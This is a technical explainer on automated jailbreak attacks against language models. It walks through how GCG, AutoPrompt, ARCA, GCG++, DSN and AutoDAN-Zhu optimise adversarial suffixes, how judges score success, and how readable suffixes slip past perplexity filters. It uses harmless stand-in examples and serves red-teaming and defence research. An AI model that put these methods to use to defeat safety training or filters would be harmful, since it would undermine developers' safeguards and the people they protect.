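# Gradient-based and logit-based attacks on language models: what each optimises and how readable the resulting prompts are

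## What the attacker can see, and what "logit-based" means

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, often as role-plays or invented scenarios. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which automates the work. GCG adds a string of text after the user's request and keeps changing the string until the model complies. This string, called an adversarial suffix, usually looks like gibberish.

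GCG is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker can inspect the model's internal workings. Surveys commonly divide white-box attacks that search for a prompt into gradient-based and logit-based attacks. Gradient-based attacks have a reputation for producing garbled prompts, which matters to defenders because an automatic filter catches gibberish far more easily than ordinary English. But that reputation depends on labels that different authors use in different ways.

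### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. They add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

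Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits affect them. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, so an attacker who can read the probability of every token can calculate the logits up to an additive constant. In practice, "access to logits" and "access to output probabilities" therefore mean much the same thing.

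To write a response, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a sequence of tokens is the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it.

### The target prefix and the attack loss

Take a harmless stand-in for a forbidden request: a model that refuses to write limericks, and a user who wants one about rain. The attacker tries to make the model open its answer with an agreeable phrase, the target prefix, such as "Sure, here is a limerick about rain". The attack loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of that phrase:

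attack loss = −log p(target prefix | prompt)

If the model gives the prefix a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. A suffix that raises the probability to 0.3 lowers the loss to 1.2.

Zou and colleagues targeted an opening phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it, because they expected a model whose most likely opening is agreement to go on to deliver the rest. A complete forbidden answer would prescribe one wording where many would do, and it would fit only a single request, while they wanted a suffix that works on many. The first token alone is not enough, because a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely. Repeating the request in the opening phrase ties the agreement to the right subject.

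GCG and related attacks use the token gradient to decide which token to change, since the loss only measures how good a prompt is. The model's input at each position is equivalent to a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the token in that position and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The loss is a smooth function of these numbers, so it has a slope for every vocabulary token at every position in the suffix. If the slope is 0.1 for the current token and −0.9 for another, the gradient predicts that replacing the first with the second will lower the loss by 1.0. This prediction is approximate because it treats the loss as a straight line, while replacing a token is a large jump, so the attacker still has to run the model on the new prompt to learn its true loss.

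### Perplexity

The attack loss is computed on the first words of the response and has no term for how natural the prompt is. The usual measure of naturalness is perplexity. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. If the last probability drops to 0.0001, the perplexity rises about sevenfold, to 20. One odd token would have a smaller effect in a long prompt, because the average covers more tokens.

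Some software leaves out the exponential. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that includes its own experiments, tests a perplexity filter that applies its threshold to the average itself, which would be 1.04 and 3.00 in the two examples. This filter also scores the model's candidate responses, whereas the method it derives from uses a separate model to score incoming prompts. The term "perplexity filter" can therefore refer to a filter on either prompts or responses.

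### Weights, probabilities or text alone

Hong and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, architecture and gradients. A gray-box attacker has limited signals such as log-probabilities, and a black-box attacker can only send prompts and read answers. Computing the token gradient requires the weights, because it means working backwards through every layer. The attack loss needs only the log-probabilities of the target prefix. So a gray-box attacker can score any candidate prompt and keep the best one, but has no gradient to guide the choice of the next candidate. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) makes the same distinction.

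Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a different survey also labelled *SoK*, instead count logits among the privileged internal information that defines a white-box attack. BEAST, which builds prompts by beam search without gradients, is therefore white-box in their scheme. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) classes it as grey-box and describes it as working from the target's log-probabilities.

An attacker's access to a model limits which methods they can use but doesn't determine which one they choose. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can still run a search that never computes a gradient, and many researchers do, so the label "white-box" doesn't identify which signal an attack used.

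### How researchers decide that an attack worked

A model can begin with the target prefix and then refuse or ramble, so a low loss does not prove that the attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of test requests on which the attack worked, and a judge has to decide whether it worked on each one. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success, and noted that deciding this might take human judgment.

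The judge that needs the least computation checks for refusal phrases. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), a response counts as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, does not open with a blocking or error message from the provider, and has at least ten characters. Applying this rule to some 215,000 responses takes almost no computation, but it makes mistakes in both directions. Hong and colleagues give an example of each with a similar judge. In one, the prompt hid a key word in a picture made of typed characters. The model misread the word and offered harmless advice on supporting children, and the judge recorded a success because the model had not refused. In the other, the model complied with a harmful request, but the judge recorded a refusal because the answer happened to contain terms on its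 list.

Many studies therefore have a second language model judge the content of the response. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared several judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time. The judge from the GCG work agreed about 80% of the time and had a false positive rate of 23%. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses. In all five of its errors, it counted a safe response as a successful attack.

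Model judges can agree closely in one test and less closely in another. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports only moderate correlations between the verdicts of different model judges on the same responses. A judge's verdict also depends on its input. Hong and colleagues ran the HarmBench classifier twice on the same saved responses. The classifier reads a description of the requested behaviour alongside each response. When the description was the attacker's full prompt, it marked 83–94% of the responses as harmful, depending on which model had helped write the prompts, compared with 3–18% when the description was the original plain request.

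Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that, under a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. Success rates from papers that use different judges are therefore a weak basis for ranking attacks.

### How one survey divides white-box attacks

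*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into gradient-based, logits-based and fine-tuning-based. It defines gradient-based attacks as those that construct the prompt from the target model's gradients, and logits-based attacks as those that construct it from the logits of the output tokens. Fine-tuning-based attacks retrain the model on harmful examples, so they don't search for a prompt.

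The survey's takeaways on gradient-based and logits-based attacks are easy to misread as a comparison of readability, because they describe different texts, the prompt and the model's response. Yi and colleagues write that gradient-based attacks can lead to nonsensical *inputs*, which defences against high-perplexity text easily reject. They warn that logits-based attacks may make the model's *output* less fluent by forcing it to choose improbable tokens.

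The takeaways also contain a counterexample to the simple view of gradients. They credit two attacks in the gradient-based class, ARCA and AutoDAN-Zhu, with progress towards readable text. (AutoDAN-Zhu is one of two different attacks called AutoDAN; the second half of the name is that of its first author.)

### Four uses of logits

The term "logit-based" covers four different things. In one, the attacker uses the model's output probabilities to choose prompt tokens. Random search, the simplest example, changes a few suffix tokens at random and keeps the change if it makes the first token of the target prefix more likely. It needs no gradient, but Yi and colleagues discuss it under gradient-based attacks, among the efforts to reduce the computation those attacks require.

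*COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses logits to store the prompt itself. The draft prompt is a table with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. The attack adjusts the numbers in the table and then decodes it into text. These logits represent the attacker's draft and are separate from the target model's scores for its next token. The adjustments follow gradients, so the attack fits both of the survey's classes.

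An attack can also compute its loss directly on logits. GCG++, a variant of GCG, replaces the log-probability with a hinge loss, which compares the target token's logit with the highest logit of any other token. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the second token is the target, its logit is 1 below the highest, and the attack tries to close that gap. Using logits directly avoids the softmax, which can make the gradient too small to be of much use. In a loose sense every attack loss is "logit-based", including GCG's, because the probabilities are computed from logits.

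Finally, decoding attacks change the response's logits as the model generates it, or change how the model picks tokens from those logits, while leaving the prompt unchanged. The survey's warning about incoherent responses refers to these attacks.

| What the attack does with logits | Example | Uses gradients? | Text it works on | Class in Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads output probabilities to choose prompt tokens | Random search | No | Prompt | Gradient-based |
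| Stores the prompt as a table of logits | COLD-Attack | Yes | Prompt | Logits-based |
| Computes the loss on logits | GCG++ | Yes | Prompt | Gradient-based |
| Alters logits during decoding | Forcing low-ranked tokens | No | Response | Logits-based |

Random search is classed as gradient-based and COLD-Attack as logits-based, though one would expect the reverse. The logits-based class also groups COLD-Attack, which uses gradients to generate prompts, with attacks that generate no prompt.

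Later surveys define "logit-based" in different ways. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes logit-based attacks as assuming partial access and using output probabilities rather than full gradients, although it includes COLD-Attack among its examples. *Innocence in the Crossfire* (Nandi, Joshi and Chakraborty, 2025) similarly describes an attacker who keeps changing the prompt and watches how the output probabilities shift, which fits random search well. *Adversarial Reframing* (Sakib, Kar and Das, 2026) defines the class as attacks that optimise continuous representations of the prompt, which fits COLD-Attack and excludes random search. Hong and colleagues treat decoding attacks as a separate gray-box group and label COLD-Attack gradient-based. Mia and colleagues have no logit-based class and sort white-box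 attacks by whether the main mechanism is a gradient, a search procedure such as beam or genetic search, or the manipulation of the model's internal representations.

Because the meaning of "logit-based" is so unstable, it makes more sense to ask which design choice makes a prompt readable. It could be the signal that guides the search (gradients or output probabilities) or a readability term, which is a part of the objective or a limit on the candidate tokens that favours text to which a language model assigns high probability. Guo and colleagues search for a text y that meets a list of conditions, where c₁(y) = 1 if the attack works and c₂(y) = 1 if the text is fluent. These conditions are separate, so an attack can work without its text being fluent.

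If gradients cause the garbling, a gradient-guided search should produce garbled prompts even with a readability term, and a search without gradients should produce readable prompts even without the term. If the garbling instead comes from the lack of a readability term, prompts should be readable with the term and garbled without it, whether or not the search uses gradients.

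## Gradient-guided token replacement and why its prompts are garbled

GCG is the main reason gradient-based attacks are known for producing gibberish prompts. The technique behind it is older than chatbots, and researchers first used it to make classifiers mislabel ordinary text.

### From HotFlip to AutoPrompt

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) looked for small edits that make a text classifier give the wrong answer. Their main target was a classifier that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. In one story, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

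Testing every possible edit would mean running the classifier once for each character of the alphabet at each position in the text. HotFlip instead estimates the effects of all the edits from the slopes of the loss, which take one forward and one backward pass through the classifier to compute. It then uses a beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at each stage, to look for edits that work well together. GCG later used the same slope calculation with tokens, but to lower a jailbreak's attack loss rather than raise a classifier's loss.

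The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when success required the classifier to be 90% confident in the wrong topic. The altered stories stayed readable, and people sorted them by topic with a median accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 87.5% for the originals.

Replacing whole words was harder, because a new word can change the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a replacement only if the two words had the same part of speech and similar embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words), and they left common function words alone. As early as 2017, then, gradient-guided search with restricted candidates produced readable sentences that made sense. In one scathing film review, for example, it changed "good" to "terrific". But the rules left few options, and the attack produced only 41 successful examples with one or two replacements,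 2% of the reviews that the classifier had judged correctly.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used gradients to find out what BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that fill in blanks, had learned. It inserts a few "trigger" tokens between an input, such as a film review, and a blank, and searches for triggers that make the right word likely to fill the blank. It uses the gradient to shortlist promising tokens for one trigger position at a time. It then runs the model on each shortlisted token and keeps the best, whereas HotFlip chooses its edits by their estimated effect.

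The best trigger for judging film reviews with RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it, the model classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a natural sentence the researchers wrote. The trigger wasn't meant to get past a safety rule or filter, so garbling also occurs outside jailbreaks. Triggers could still include words related to the task, such as "striker" and "defensive" in the one for the position an athlete plays. Shin and colleagues list the prompts' lack of interpretability as a limitation of the method.

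### One step of GCG

GCG applies the same idea to the attack loss. The suffix has a fixed number of tokens and typically starts as a row of exclamation marks. GCG then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the token gradient at every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the most negative slopes.
3. Draw a random sample of single-token replacements from the shortlists.
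4. Run the model on each resulting prompt to get its exact attack loss.
5. Make the replacement with the lowest exact loss and discard the rest.

The ranking in step 2 can ignore the current token's slope, because subtracting it would shift every prediction at that position by the same amount. The published algorithm carries out step 5 even if the best replacement in the sample makes the suffix worse.

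AutoPrompt compares replacements at one position chosen in advance, whereas GCG compares them across the whole suffix. To find one suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues sum the gradients and losses for several requests, adding a new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. They can also sum gradients from several models if the models split text into the same tokens.

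### Why the estimate needs an exact check

The gradient can't reliably predict the effect of replacing a token because the change is too large. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses gradients to find tokens that models handle badly, points out that a linear estimate is most accurate close to its starting point. AutoPrompt and GCG compensate for the estimate's errors by testing large batches of candidates.

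*TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that GCG can rank a long, poorly aimed move above a short, well-aimed one, even though its estimate is least reliable over long distances. GCG scores a replacement by multiplying how far it moves the embedding by how well that move lines up with the direction in which the loss falls fastest. For example, a move with a length of 10 and an alignment of 0.2 would score 2.0, while a move with a length of 2 and an alignment of 0.9 would score 1.8.

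*ADAPT* (2026) measured how noisy the estimate is in a different task, that of finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. Many of the sampled candidates were only slightly better than one would otherwise expect, but the top ranks occasionally included exceptionally good ones. The estimate also favoured certain common tokens and undervalued others that did lower the loss.

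These errors are tolerable because the attack still computes the true loss before choosing a replacement. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this tolerance to skip the backward pass. It instead uses a simple linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal state during the forward pass.

### A worked example

Suppose the attacker wants a model to answer "Yes" to a harmless question, and the current loss is 4.0, which means that "Yes" has a probability of 1.8%. Four tokens could replace the one at a certain position in the suffix:

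| Candidate | Predicted change in loss | Predicted loss | Exact loss | Log-probability as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 | −13 |
| B | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | −12 |
| C | −0.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | −2 |
| D | −0.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | −1 |

The last column gives the probability a language model assigns to each token based on the preceding text. GCG does not compute this number. C and D would read naturally, while A and B would look like errors.

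With a shortlist of two, GCG keeps A and B and drops both readable tokens before running the model on any of the four. Assume the random sample includes both A and B. Running the model shows that A, which looked best, barely helps, with a loss of 3.8 instead of the predicted 2.0. GCG chooses B, which has a loss of 2.6 and raises the probability of "Yes" to 7.4%.

The estimate undervalued C, which would have lowered the loss to 3.1. But a longer shortlist would not have made the suffix more readable, because B would still have had the lowest exact loss. GCG chooses B for an improvement of 0.5 in the attack loss, even though B is about 22,000 (e^10) times less likely than C as text. The exact check corrects only errors in the estimated attack loss, so it does not make the suffix more readable.

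### Where the garbling comes from

The probability that a language model would write a given prompt followed by the target prefix is a product of two factors:

p(prompt) × p(target prefix | prompt)

GCG's loss measures only how likely the target prefix is given the prompt. A replacement that makes the prompt itself a million times less likely still lowers the loss if it makes the target prefix slightly more likely.

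The search can also draw on the whole vocabulary, which includes word fragments, punctuation, pieces of code and characters from other scripts. Only a small share of these tokens would fit at any given point in an English sentence. In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) accept that suffixes written by another language model may be easier to read, but argue that real attackers can use any token, so a safety test limited to such suffixes may be too weak.

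Shrinking the vocabulary does not necessarily make prompts more readable. When Shin and colleagues used AutoPrompt to test language models' factual knowledge, they banned proper nouns and any token that appeared as an answer in the training data, to keep the answers out of the prompts. The prompts were still garbled. A ban improves readability only if it removes tokens that don't fit the surrounding text.

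The order of the edits also makes the prompt less readable. People usually choose each word to follow the ones before it, but GCG might replace the ninth token, then the third, then the ninth again, so a token that fit its neighbours can stop fitting when they are replaced a few steps later. Because GCG changes one token per step, it also has trouble moving from one grammatical sentence to another. Turning "two cats sleep" into "one cat sleeps" takes three replacements, and the first could give "one cats sleep". GCG makes the other two only if each has a lower attack loss than every other candidate at that step. It also can't insert a missing word, because the length is fixed.

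The gradient isn't needed to explain why the tokens are odd. A search that drew replacements at random and scored them with the same loss would also ignore readability, draw on the same vocabulary and edit the prompt in the same disorderly way. The gradient may still influence which odd tokens appear, given the biases that *ADAPT* found.

### What GCG achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt and with PEZ and GBDA, two methods that optimise continuous stand-ins for tokens. In the hardest test, the model had to output an exact string. On Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings, AutoPrompt for 25%, and PEZ and GBDA for none. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained more thoroughly to refuse, the rates were 57% for GCG, 3% for AutoPrompt and zero for the other two. GCG and AutoPrompt tested the same number of candidates per step, so GCG's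 advantage came from comparing replacements at every position.

The gap was smaller when any reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request counted as a success. With a separate suffix for each request, GCG reached 99% on Vicuna and 56% on Llama-2, compared with 95% and 45% for AutoPrompt. The gap on Llama-2 widened when a single suffix was optimised on 25 requests and tested on 100 new ones. GCG's suffix succeeded on 84% of the new requests and AutoPrompt's on 35%.

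Some suffixes also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers could not see. When a request counted as a success if any of several suffixes worked, the success rates were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. More optimisation did not always help, because transfer to other models rose at first, then began to fall while the loss on the original models levelled off. These results made GCG a standard test, but they were measured on the models of 2023.

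### Newer models and other positions

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three newer open models. As judged by GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% to Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% to GPT-OSS-20B. A simple check for refusal phrases gave much higher figures for the two smaller models, 93.3% and 68.7%. On all three models, GCG succeeded more often with requests for harmful code than with general harmful requests, reaching 12.3% on GPT-OSS-20B.

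Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack with GCG. Their evidence is thin, because they tested only three models, each from a different developer, and these differ in training as well as size. Their search was also much smaller than the one in 2023, which may have hurt GCG most on the model that was hardest to attack. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already tested GCG on models of intermediate size in *Don't Say No*. By the HarmBench classifier, it succeeded on 59% of requests to Llama-3-8B, 40% to Llama-3.1-8B, 65% to Qwen2-7B and 56% to Gemma2-9B. The two studies used different judges and search budgets, but these rates do not suggest that success declines steadily with size.

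Attacks have become harder to transfer to commercial models. Zhou and colleagues tried suffixes from GCG and from their own variant of it on GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models, and none worked.

The adversarial tokens need not come after the request. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, also used GCG to optimise tokens placed before it, on five models with about 7 billion parameters each:

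| Model | Tokens before the request | Tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

Neither position is better on every model. Eddoubi and colleagues also tried each string both before and after the request and counted a success if either worked. For strings optimised to come before the request, this raised the success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99%. Some increase is expected, since a second attempt can't lower the rate, but the effect was sometimes large. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2 succeeded on Vicuna 24% of the time in their original position and 73% when either position counted. A test that fixes the position can therefore underestimate the risk. Moving the tokens does not make the search favour readable text.

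*GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM* (Neyroud and Corley, 2026) tests GCG on LLaDA, a model that starts with a fully masked response and fills it in over several rounds instead of generating it from left to right. Suffixes mostly failed, but replacing a few tokens in the request itself worked considerably better. The altered requests were still mostly ordinary English, with an occasional stray symbol, Chinese character or misplaced word, because the search ran for only a few steps and left most of the original wording intact.

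The loss poorly predicted which prompts would work on LLaDA. It jumped from about 25 to 117 and back between similar prompts, and in one set of ten, the only prompt that worked had the third-highest loss. The study was small and exploratory, with 50 requests and little computing power, so it doesn't show that diffusion models resist GCG in general.

### Changing the loss

A low loss can be misleading on ordinary models too. Zhou and colleagues sampled suffixes throughout a GCG run and found that the suffix with the lowest loss did not have the highest success rate. They attribute this to averaging the loss over the target prefix. Suppose a prefix has five tokens. If the first has a loss of 3.0 and the other four have losses of 0.1, the average is 0.68. If all five have a loss of 0.8, the average is 0.8. But the model opens with the right token only 5% of the time in the first case, compared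 with 45% in the second. A response that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to comply.

The DSN attack (short for "Don't Say No") gives the earliest tokens of the prefix up to twice the weight of the last. It also penalises refusal phrases such as "sorry, I cannot". The penalty for a phrase with probability p is −log(1 − p), which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.01. A simpler penalty, log p, would fall without limit as p approached zero, so the search could keep lowering its loss by making an already unlikely refusal even less likely. As measured by the HarmBench classifier, DSN raised the success rate from 40% to 61% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 59% to 62% on Llama-3-8B. It increased the running time on Llama-2 by less than 1%.

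GCG++, which Sitawarin and colleagues introduced, uses the hinge loss instead. For each token of the target prefix, this is

max(0, highest logit of any other token − logit of the target token)

In the earlier example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the second token as the target, the hinge loss is 1 and the usual loss is 1.41. If the target's logit rises to 3, the hinge loss falls to 0, while the usual loss is still 0.35. A model that always picks its most likely token would now write the target, so raising the logit further would not change the output. It would not lower the hinge loss either, so the search can focus on target tokens that are not yet the most likely. Sitawarin and colleagues took this loss from earlier work on image classifiers.

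GCG++ made Llama-2-7B produce the target prefix word for word on 80% of requests, compared with 56% for GCG with the same number of steps. With twice as many steps, GCG++ reached 94%, while GCG stayed at 56%. Most of the gain came from adding a space to the start of the target prefix, which alone raised GCG's rate from 56% to 76%. Llama-2 strongly tends to begin its responses with a space, and the original GCG code left it out of the target.

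Sitawarin and colleagues also tested GCG++ without gradients, drawing the candidate replacements at random. This version still reached 78%, which beats the original GCG, though it also had the benefit of the better target. They conclude that gradients are only moderately useful for attacks of this kind. Removing the gradient does not make the suffixes readable, because the replacements still come from an open vocabulary and the objective still has no term for the suffix's likelihood.

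Both GCG++ and DSN keep GCG's search, although Yi and colleagues class DSN as logits-based. The new losses in both methods measure the response more usefully, but they still don't penalise unlikely prompts. In the worked example, a better loss might change which of the four candidates wins, but the search would pick C or D only if one of them happened to have the lowest loss on the response.

Zhou and colleagues also put the DSN loss into AutoDAN-Zhu, which builds its suffix from left to right and takes readability into account when choosing each token. They replaced the part of the objective that concerns the response and kept every other setting. They measured attack success rather than readability, but the new loss did not remove the preference for likely tokens from AutoDAN-Zhu's search.

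## Adding a readability term to a gradient-guided search

Several methods from 2023 added a readability term to a gradient-guided search. Two early ones, ARCA and a version of GCG with a perplexity penalty, changed tokens in a string of fixed length and had limited success. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoDAN-Zhu, which instead wrote its suffix one token at a time from left to right and produced readable English. This result suggests that using gradients does not by itself make prompts garbled.

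### ARCA

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) introduced ARCA, a method for finding prompts that lead to surprising or unwanted output. They ran it on GPT-2 and GPT-J, which continue a text and were not trained to refuse. In one task, ARCA searched for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the name of a US senator. It found "Obama challenger" for Mitt Romney and "Florida governor" for Rick Scott.

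Like AutoPrompt, ARCA updates one position at a time, using a gradient to shortlist tokens and then checking the shortlist exactly. It averages the gradients at several random tokens, because the gradient at a single token is a poor guide to distant ones. ARCA can also search for the output along with the prompt. When it updates an output token, one run of the model gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary given the preceding text, so ARCA doesn't need to estimate those probabilities.

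These changes made the search stronger, but Jones and colleagues found that its prompts were often unnatural or gibberish. They therefore added the prompt's average log-probability to the objective and, in some runs, kept the prompt's opening words fixed. Zhu and colleagues point out that the readable prompts from this method have at most three tokens, which is too short to jailbreak a chatbot.

The model being attacked also affects how natural a prompt looks. When Jones and colleagues moved from GPT-2 to the larger GPT-J, ARCA's prompts became more natural even without a readability term. The prompts' log-perplexity under GPT-3 was 0.6 to 5 points lower, depending on their length, so their perplexity fell by a factor of between 1.8 and about 150.

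### GCG with a perplexity penalty

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, added a penalty for unlikely text to GCG's loss:

combined loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × average negative log-probability of the text

When α is 0, the search is ordinary GCG. As α increased, the success rate quickly fell below that of the harmful requests with no suffix. The search could not find text that was both likely and effective. Success also varied with suffix length. With α at 0.1, the average success rate was 34% for suffixes of 5 tokens, 52% for 10 and 32% for 20.

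Research outside jailbreaking also combines two losses in this way. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) pairs a fluency loss with one that makes a text harder to translate.

Later papers use the name GCG-reg for GCG with a perplexity penalty. In the version that Zhu and colleagues tested, the penalty applies only to the exact check, so GCG still shortlists candidates by token gradient alone. In the preceding section's worked example, GCG shortlists the two garbled candidates, A and B, so it never checks the readable ones, C and D. B has a lower attack loss than A and is slightly more likely as text, so GCG picks B however heavy the penalty is.

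A better shortlist would only partly solve the problem, because replacing a token in the middle of a string also changes the probability of the tokens after it. In the earlier example, "one cats sleep" is less likely than the sentences before and after it in the search, so the penalty discourages a step that the search needs. Zhu and colleagues note that changing an early word can alter the meaning of a whole sentence, whereas changing one pixel in an attack on an image hardly affects the scene.

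Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, found that many local repairs can leave a prompt in a mix of languages. Their attack penalises perplexity but draws its replacements from a language model's predictions instead of a token gradient, and it can insert and delete tokens. When they started from a long random string, patches of text appeared and grew, each in a single language. One prompt ended up with sections in English, French and Japanese. Starting from an empty string or from human-written text avoided the problem.

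### How AutoDAN-Zhu writes a suffix

AutoDAN-Zhu starts with an empty suffix and adds tokens at the end. For each new position, it works as follows:

1. Put a random token at the end of the suffix.
2. Compute the token gradient at that position, along with the probability of every possible next token given the request and the suffix so far.
3. Combine the two into a score for each token and shortlist the highest-scoring ones.
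4. Run the model on each shortlisted token to get its exact attack loss, and combine this with the token's log-probability.
5. Sample a token from the shortlist, favouring high scores, and repeat from step 2 until the same token comes out on top twice.
6. Fix the last token sampled and move on to the next position.

The score in step 3 is

shortlist score = −w₁ × slope of the attack loss for the token + log p(token | request and suffix so far)

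and the score in step 4 is

exact score = −w₂ × attack loss with the token in place + log p(token | request and suffix so far)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of the attack relative to readability. The second term is the same in both formulas, and it is exact because the new token has nothing after it in the suffix. A single run of the model is therefore enough to calculate how much each token in the vocabulary would change the suffix's log-probability. If the new token were in the middle of a fixed string, the same calculation would take a separate run for every candidate.

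Each token also has to follow from the user's request, so the suffix reads as a continuation of it. Sampling in step 5 resembles how a language model normally generates text and lets different runs produce different suffixes.

### The four candidates again

Suppose the position in the earlier example is the last one in the suffix, and both weights are 3. The shortlist score for A is 3 × 2.0 − 13 = −7.0, and its exact score is −3 × 3.8 − 13 = −24.4. (As before, the score ignores the current token's slope.)

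| Candidate | Predicted change in loss | Exact loss | Log-probability as text | Shortlist score | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | 3.8 | −13 | −7.0 | −24.4 |
| B | −1.6 | 2.6 | −12 | −7.2 | −19.8 |
| C | −0.5 | 3.1 | −2 | −0.5 | −11.3 |
| D | −0.1 | 3.9 | −1 | −0.7 | −12.7 |

A shortlist of two now contains C and D instead of A and B, and C has the higher exact score. If the chance of sampling each token is proportional to e raised to its exact score, the search picks C about 80% of the time and D about 20%. C fits the sentence, but it raises the probability of "Yes" from 1.8% to only 4.5%, while B would have raised it to 7.4%.

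B's loss is 0.5 lower than C's, but its log-probability is 10 lower, so B beats C in the exact check only if the weight on the loss is above 20. B reaches that check only if w₁ is above about 9 in this example.

Zhu and colleagues set the attack term's weight separately for the shortlist and the exact check, because the gradient and the exact loss are on different scales. They made the weight much larger in the exact check, where it harms readability less if the shortlist has already removed most of the tokens that don't fit. When they took readability out of the shortlist, the suffixes' perplexity rose above 100, although the exact check still included it. Removing the attack term from either stage reduced the success rate almost to zero.

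### How the balance adapts to each position

Some positions in a sentence allow more choices of token than others. Many words can follow "by", but after "by inject" the next token is almost certainly "ing". The first position has high entropy, meaning the probability is spread over many options, and the second has low entropy.

The sum of the two terms adapts to this without any change in the weights. Suppose five words each have a probability of 0.2 at some position. The readability term is then the same for all five, a log-probability of −1.6, so the search picks the one with the lowest attack loss. At the next position, one token has a probability of 0.99 and the best alternative has 0.001, a difference of 6.9 in log-probability. With a weight of 3 on the attack loss, the search would pick the alternative only if it lowered that loss by at least 2.3 more than the expected token did.

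Zhu and colleagues give a real example of each kind of position. Adding the attack term replaced four of the five top-ranked tokens at the position with many natural continuations, but only one at the position with few. The search therefore steers the text mostly at positions where many tokens would read naturally.

### Success and perplexity compared with GCG-reg

Zhu and colleagues optimised each suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 25 others. They counted a response as a success if it did not begin with a known refusal phrase, and they used Vicuna-13B to compute the perplexity of the suffix. The figures are averages over five runs:

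| Model | GCG-reg: success on new requests | GCG-reg: perplexity | AutoDAN-Zhu: success on new requests | AutoDAN-Zhu: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 86.9% | 1,143 | 88.0% | 12 |
| Guanaco-7B | 87.2% | 287 | 89.3% | 42 |
| Pythia-12B | 94.0% | 484 | 95.5% | 63 |

The success rates are nearly the same, but AutoDAN-Zhu's perplexity is between 7 and 95 times lower. Its suffixes for Vicuna are more predictable than ordinary user prompts, which had a median perplexity of 126. The results for Pythia are weak evidence of either attack's strength, because that model complied with 84% of the requests without any suffix.

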